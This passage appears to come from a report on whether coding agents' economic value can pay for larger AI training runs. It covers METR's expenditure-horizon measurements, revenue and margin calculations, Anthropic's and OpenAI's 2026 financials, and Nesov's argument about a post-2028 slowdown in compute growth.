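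Six models then tried to speed up an existing record, with up to $10,000 each for tokens and computing. METR retested their solutions, because random variation can make a useless change look like an improvement. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no real progress. The other four had horizons between $600 and about $3,000, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest.

Experiments accounted for 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, partly because the agents had constant access to 32 chips and probably used them inefficiently. Cheaper tokens would therefore have saved little. METR expects a better harness to cut the cost but not to change the horizons much, because the agents' progress had levelled off.

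The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the ideas from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mergeable, but those ideas produced only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The headline horizons are based on the full speed-up, including the part that wasn't mergeable. Opus 4.8 achieved about as much for $3,300 as a human would for the same money. If only 60% of that was mergeable, the buyer got about $2,000 worth of usable work.

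The result also depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR acknowledges this weakness but argues that comparisons between models should be more stable. Those comparisons are only roughly stable, since GPT-5.5 comes out ahead when human work is cheapest.

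### A version for pull requests

Training speed is a single number, but a pull request is either merged or not, and some merged changes are worth far more than others. A similar test for coding could use a large backlog of recent issues from one project, with developers who know the code setting a price for each fix. The score would be the total price of the changes that maintainers merge, so a five-hour fix would count for more than a corrected typo. Maintainers would review changes without knowing whether a human or an AI wrote them. The budget would have to cover tokens, automatic checks, review and abandoned runs.

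Suppose every issue in the backlog would cost $120 to fix by hand. An agent might do the easy ones first, with results like these (the figures are invented):

| Total spending | Agent changes merged | Human changes for the same money |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 20 | 8 |
| $2,000 | 28 | 17 |
| $3,000 | 32 | 25 |
| $4,000 | 34 | 33 |
| $5,000 | 35 | 42 |

The expenditure horizon is a little over $4,000, but the buyer saves the most by stopping well before that. The first $1,000 spent on the agent buys 20 changes that would cost $2,400 by hand, which saves $1,400. The second $1,000 buys only eight more, slightly fewer than a human would complete for the same money. METR calls this $1,400 the "cost saving" and thinks it reflects an agent's economic value somewhat better than the expenditure horizon does.

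The test would need issues that no model has seen in training, drawn from a backlog where agents haven't already fixed the easy ones, since the harder issues left over would make the next agent look worse. Maintainers would also have to track the merged changes for several months, so that the cost of fixing later faults counts against the person or agent that introduced them. Repeating the test with each new model would show whether the amount of work they can do more cheaply than people grows as fast as agents' time horizons.

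## Whether paid coding work can justify larger training runs

Even if coding agents save buyers money, their developers must also recover the cost of training, which several writers treat as a condition for further scaling. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about computing trends on LessWrong, argues that funding can't keep growing at its current pace past about 2029 "if AI doesn't deliver a transformative commercial success by then." *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes the loop that such success would sustain, in which "better AI begets more revenue begets more compute begets better AI." Benjamin Todd makes the same point in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game.

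They all write about AI revenue in general, but You and Bye think better coding agents may explain why it grew so fast in 2026.

### What a training run has to earn

Coding work can pay for a larger run only if all of these are true:

1. Buyers go on paying for agents' work.
2. They pay more than it costs to serve them.
3. The larger run lets the company sell enough extra work, or serve the same work more cheaply.
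4. The company earns its margin before competitors overtake the model.

Let *K* be the cost of the run, *m* the share of revenue left after serving customers, and *L* the number of years the model sells at that margin. The added sales must then reach an annual rate of

*K*/(*mL*).

A $5 billion run sold for a year at a 50% margin therefore needs $10 billion of added revenue. That is a realistic size for the example. According to a press report cited by Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025. The required sales rate depends heavily on how long the model stays competitive:

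| Margin after serving | Sold for 4 months | Sold for 6 months | Sold for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $37.5 billion a year | $25 billion a year | $12.5 billion |
| 50% | $30 billion a year | $20 billion a year | $10 billion |
| 66% | $22.7 billion a year | $15.2 billion a year | $7.6 billion |

Claude Code cost He and colleagues' company $856 per developer in April 2026. At that monthly rate, it would take about 970,000 developers, or roughly 3% of the world's software engineers, to bring in $10 billion a year.

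The new model also has to bring in revenue that existing models would not have. You and Bye expect revenue to grow for a while even if models stop improving, because more people will start using the existing ones. If sales rise by $10 billion after a launch but would have risen by $6 billion anyway, the new model has earned only $2 billion towards its $5 billion cost.

A training run can also pay for itself by making the same work cheaper to serve. A company with $20 billion of sales and a 50% margin spends $10 billion on serving. A model that halved this cost would save $5 billion in a year if the company didn't have to lower its prices, but it may have to. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic says Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5 while preserving the company's margins. If the price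 of a task falls by 40% and the margin stays the same, the company has to sell 67% more tasks to earn as much as before.

### How buyers respond to their bills

Many companies spent more on AI in 2025 and 2026 than they had planned. A software executive quoted in IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills* says that budgets ran out early in the year and that companies struggled to name a business benefit. Uber overran its budget for AI tools and then introduced a cap. The security chief at Domino Data Lab, a software company, replaced unlimited use with monthly token budgets based on how much value the company expected each employee to add. Ramp, which sells expense-management software, bars its staff from using frontier models for some tasks that run repeatedly overnight.

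GitHub has also moved its coding assistant, Copilot, to metered billing. Under a flat subscription, the provider bears the cost of heavy use. Someone who pays $20 a month and starts two $1.50 runs every working day uses about $60 worth of tokens in that month. With metered billing, the customer pays for those runs and has a reason to consider whether each is worth the price, so revenue becomes better evidence that the agent is useful.

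Ramp's data from late 2026 show that companies' AI spending has slowed while their token use has kept growing. Its lead economist, Ara Kharazian, attributes this mainly to price competition between the large frontier developers. He says customers are still buying the most capable models, which have become much cheaper, and that open-weight models play only a marginal role. Demand therefore remains, but developers earn less for each unit of work. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so the cuts took away only about a tenth of the growth.

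The research firm Gartner predicts that AI coding will cost more than developers' salaries by 2028, according to Hale (2026) in *'Token discipline will not emerge through developer choice alone'*. At He and colleagues' company, spending on Claude Code would have to grow about 22-fold from its April level to match the cost of a full-time engineer at $120 an hour. It would reach that level by the end of 2028 if it grew a little over threefold a year. OpenAI's researchers have already passed it at list prices, with a median of $2,400 a day, or $300 an hour over an eight-hour day.

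But companies can't afford such bills unless output rises. If a developer's tokens cost as much as the developer, output has to double to keep the cost of each change the same. AI raised output 1.46-fold at He and colleagues' company. With that gain and token spending equal to salary, each change would cost 37% more than without AI. The forecast therefore assumes either much more capable agents or buyers who get more from them than faster code.

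Large customers have increased their spending so far. The number of organisations that pay Anthropic $100,000 or more a year grew from under 1,000 to almost 12,000 in twelve months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. About 250 spend at least $10 million. But Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, note that five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is an average of about $1.7 billion each. Many customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time.

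### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn and spend

Anthropic first published its accounts in October 2026, in the prospectus for its planned share sale, and added third-quarter results in November. OpenAI is still private, and its figures come from investor documents that The Wall Street Journal saw, as Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. All the quarterly figures are probably unaudited, since US companies normally have only their full-year accounts audited.

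| 2026, billions of dollars | Anthropic, second quarter | Anthropic, third quarter | OpenAI, second quarter | OpenAI, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 11.6 | 17.0 | about 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% | −150% | −109% |
| Adjusted operating result | +2.2 | +2.6 | −10.1 | −10.9 |

Anthropic's adjusted figures leave out stock-based pay and the cost of matching employees' donations. With those included, it made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. The two companies' revenue figures aren't fully comparable either. You and Bye explain that when a customer buys tokens through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI counts only its share.

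Annualised figures, which scale a recent period up to a full year, are even less reliable. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) says that in October OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

Anthropic seems to make a large profit on serving its models. In the first half of 2026 it had $16.3 billion of revenue and spent $2.4 billion on serving paying customers, which left about 85% of revenue, up from 12% a year earlier. Tom's Hardware estimates that 66% remains after also subtracting marketing and the fees Anthropic pays to companies that resell its models. But Anthropic uses the same pool of chips for all its work and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost between customers and research. It also says demand exceeded its available computing, so its serving costs might have been higher if it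 could have served everyone.

On these figures, sales covered the cost of training. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of the year. The 66% margin comes to $10.8 billion, almost twice as much. Many of the models on sale had been trained earlier, when training cost less.

Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to about $1.70 in the third. Epoch AI puts the company's third-quarter spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion, more than in the first half of the year. Anthropic blames its operating loss mainly on capacity bought through short-term deals, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* puts that capacity at $5 billion,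 which would be about half of the quarter's computing bill.

OpenAI's sales don't cover its costs. According to Epoch AI, its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. At the third-quarter rate, its revenue would be only $40 billion a year, and it also has to pay for staff and other expenses. Investors are therefore paying for some of the computing, expecting future sales to repay them.

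It is harder to say how much of this money comes from coding. Hindustan Times attributes much of Anthropic's growth to businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work, but doesn't separate the two. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) says Anthropic overtook OpenAI in sales partly because of its coding tool. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $5.4 billion higher than the previous quarter's, or about $21.6 billion at an annual rate. If at least half of that increase came from coding, one quarter's growth in coding revenue would meet the $10 billion target in the example. This assumes that the added revenue lasts for a year and wouldn't have come without the new model.

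### Whether a better model sells more work

Revenue growth after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 is the best evidence that better models can bring in much more money. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. You and Bye suggest that coding agents had crossed a threshold of usefulness, much as chatbots did with ChatGPT. They note that OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's launch, but only threefold in 2024. Growth from coding could slow in the same way unless newer models cross another threshold, perhaps by handling large projects or office work.

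Many improvements may only help a model do the same jobs slightly better, which may earn the company that trained it little extra revenue. In Hua's comparison, developers with access to Claude Fable 5 merged about the same share of their pull requests as those using the weaker Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and commentators disagree about why. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Understanding AI) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and the company's other products is nearly saturated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, instead blames a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with OpenAI's, and customers' concerns about how long Anthropic keeps their Fable data. A larger training run would add little revenue if demand is saturated, but a better model could win back customers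 if they have moved to a competitor. Winning them back would help Anthropic without increasing the industry's total revenue.

OpenAI's results support the second explanation. Its revenue grew by about 50% in the same quarter, so demand across the two companies was still rising fast. But OpenAI also earns money from consumers and advertising, so its growth doesn't prove that demand for coding agents was rising as fast.

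The value of a model may also grow faster than the length of the tasks it can do. Earlier examples priced an eight-hour task at eight times a one-hour task, but a buyer might pay more than that because an agent that can finish the longer job needs fewer handovers. By the earlier rule, a buyer can pay up to *pH* − *v* for a run, which was $30 for the one-hour task with a 50% chance of acceptance. An eight-hour task would cost $960 by hand. If review costs $90 and the chance of acceptance is still 50%, the buyer can pay up to $390, or about $49 per human hour.

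That advantage depends on the success rate staying high. If the chance of acceptance on the longer task is 30%, the most the buyer can pay falls to $198, or about $25 an hour. So longer tasks raise what developers can charge only if agents become reliable at them and review grows more slowly than the task.

### How long the margin lasts

Cheap competitors could shorten the period in which a new model earns a high margin. In June, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the leading models by about four months. If a model cost $5 billion to train and lost all its sales to an open model after four months, it would need sales at an annual rate of $30 billion during those months to recover the training cost.

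A price cut is more likely than a sudden loss of all sales. Suppose the company must lower its price by 25% after four months, but its serving cost and the number of tasks stay the same. For each dollar's worth of work at the original price, it earns 50 cents after serving costs in the first four months and 25 cents in the next eight. To recover $5 billion in a year, it would need to sell work worth $15 billion at the original price, instead of the $10 billion needed without the price cut.

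Distillation makes imitation easier and revenue figures harder to interpret. A paying customer that trains its own model on Claude's answers may later compete with Anthropic. Asianet Newsable describes it as an open question how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from such customers. Anthropic is trying to limit distillation, and doing so could reduce its sales in the short term.

For now, other frontier developers seem to be a greater threat to margins than open models. Jin reports that OpenAI has cut the prices of its latest models to gain customers, and according to PYMNTS, OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of two of its other models. Kharazian also attributes falling prices mainly to competition between frontier developers. A developer can lose much of its margin to this competition long before an open model catches up.

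Anthropic's computing bills would continue even if its sales fell. It has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts these commitments with customers who can leave at any time. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals with stated amounts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year.

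Anthropic could avoid some of that spending. Its contract with SpaceXAI, which supplies Nvidia chips, costs about $37 billion a year at full delivery, but Anthropic can cancel it with 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. Without the contract, the average falls to about $66 billion, slightly below current revenue. That would still leave almost nothing for staff and other expenses.

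At the third quarter's ratio of $1.70 of revenue per dollar of computing, spending $103 billion a year would correspond to about $175 billion of revenue, 2.6 times the current rate. Anthropic will reach that level in less than eight months if revenue keeps growing by 47% a quarter, or in about 20 months if growth slows to 15%. Anthropic can also use the capacity to serve customers, so the return on the spending doesn't depend only on larger training runs. Long contracts should replace the expensive short-term capacity that hurt the third-quarter results.

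### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

In 2025, Nesov explained what might happen if revenue doesn't grow enough. The computing power of the largest training systems rose about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55-fold a year. Better chips accounted for a small part of this, since the computing power a dollar buys grows only about 1.4-fold a year. The rest came from developers spending about 2.35 times as much each year. A system cost $4 to $5 billion in 2024, and its successor cost $22 to $28 billion in 2026.

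At that rate, a 2028 system would cost $140 billion, which Nesov considers borderline plausible. A 2030 system would cost $770 billion, which he thinks probably can't happen unless AI is far more capable by then. Once spending stops rising, computing power would grow only 1.4-fold a year, through improvements in chips. It would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

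Nesov's figures are for building a whole system, which can be used for many training runs as well as for serving customers. His estimates assume that a run takes three and a half months. If the system lasts five years, one run uses about 6% of its life. Leaving out electricity and staff, that gives these costs:

| Year | Cost of the system | Share for one run | Added revenue needed at a 50% margin |
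|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $4.5 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 2026 | $25 billion | $1.5 billion | $2.9 billion |
| 2028 | $140 billion | $8.2 billion | $16 billion |
| 2030 | $770 billion | $45 billion | $90 billion |

The revenue needed for a single run in 2028 looks achievable if current growth continues. But the developer also has to find a profitable use for the system during the other 94% of its life. The 2030 system would cost $154 billion a year over five years, more than the combined $108 billion a year that Anthropic and OpenAI were earning in the third quarter of 2026.

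Readers of Nesov's post raised several objections. One expected the cost of data centres with Nvidia chips to fall by 30 to 60% as Nvidia's profit margins shrink. Nesov replied that even a saving of about 60% would shorten the 22-year wait by less than three years. Another reader used chip production and hardware efficiency, instead of spending, to estimate growth of about 1.56-fold a year after the slowdown. At that rate, the second 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years. A third objection was that developers need time to learn how to use larger systems, so a slowdown in computing growth by 2029 might not obviously slow AI progress until 2031 or 2032.

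Developments since 2025 make the 2028 system look more likely. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2027, up from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that one gigawatt costs $38 billion to build, so $140 billion would pay for about 3.7 gigawatts. If OpenAI reaches 12 gigawatts, a training system of that size would use less than a third of its capacity.

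AI may also need less technical progress to succeed commercially than Nesov assumed. You and Bye argue that if models keep improving and combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if progress stops then. An industry that size could support much larger systems than today's, although a $770 billion system would still cost most of a year's revenue.

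Data, as well as money, could limit larger training runs. Nesov estimates that a 2028 model could usefully train on 1,400 trillion tokens of text, while Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, contained about 240 trillion before 2023. Developers can repeat text or use other data, but he expects the returns to fall. He also thought reinforcement learning might mostly bring out abilities that a model already had. If so, even a company with ample revenue might gain too little from another large run to justify it.

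### Other reasons to train, and to stop

A developer may also fund a run that coding customers will never repay, because a model that helps to build better AI can be worth its cost without any outside sales. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making this process, called recursive self-improvement, the core of its business plan. On his reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its competitors if it fails at this. At the rate of early 2026, Anthropic was spending at least $12 billion a year on computing for research, training and internal use. A model that let the company get the same results with 40% less computing would save nearly $5 billion a year, about the cost of the run in the example.

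Competition can have a similar effect. If a company sells $40 billion of AI services a year at a 50% margin and would lose a quarter of its sales without a new model, a $5 billion training run that prevents the loss pays for itself in a year. If every developer reasons this way, they may all spend more on training even though the industry's total revenue barely changes.

The same model also earns money outside coding. OpenAI has about 100 million paying ChatGPT customers, PYMNTS reports, and expects advertising to improve its margins. Businesses use Claude for office work as well as software. Coding therefore needs to cover only part of a training run's cost, and weak demand for agents in one field could matter less if demand in others grows.

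Developers can also pay for runs with investors' money. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. It planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November. The sale would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before fees, enough for at least eleven runs costing $5 billion each. Epoch AI concluded in August, from a study of Anthropic, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing.

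But investors will eventually want a return, and some of the companies that build data centres have less money to spare. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then need to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building at that pace. Training runs can therefore keep growing for a few years even if coding revenue falls short, but that revenue becomes more important the longer the growth continues.

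Profitable coding work also doesn't guarantee a larger run. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training for safety reasons while their sales were growing quickly. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow down further unless the rest of the industry does too.
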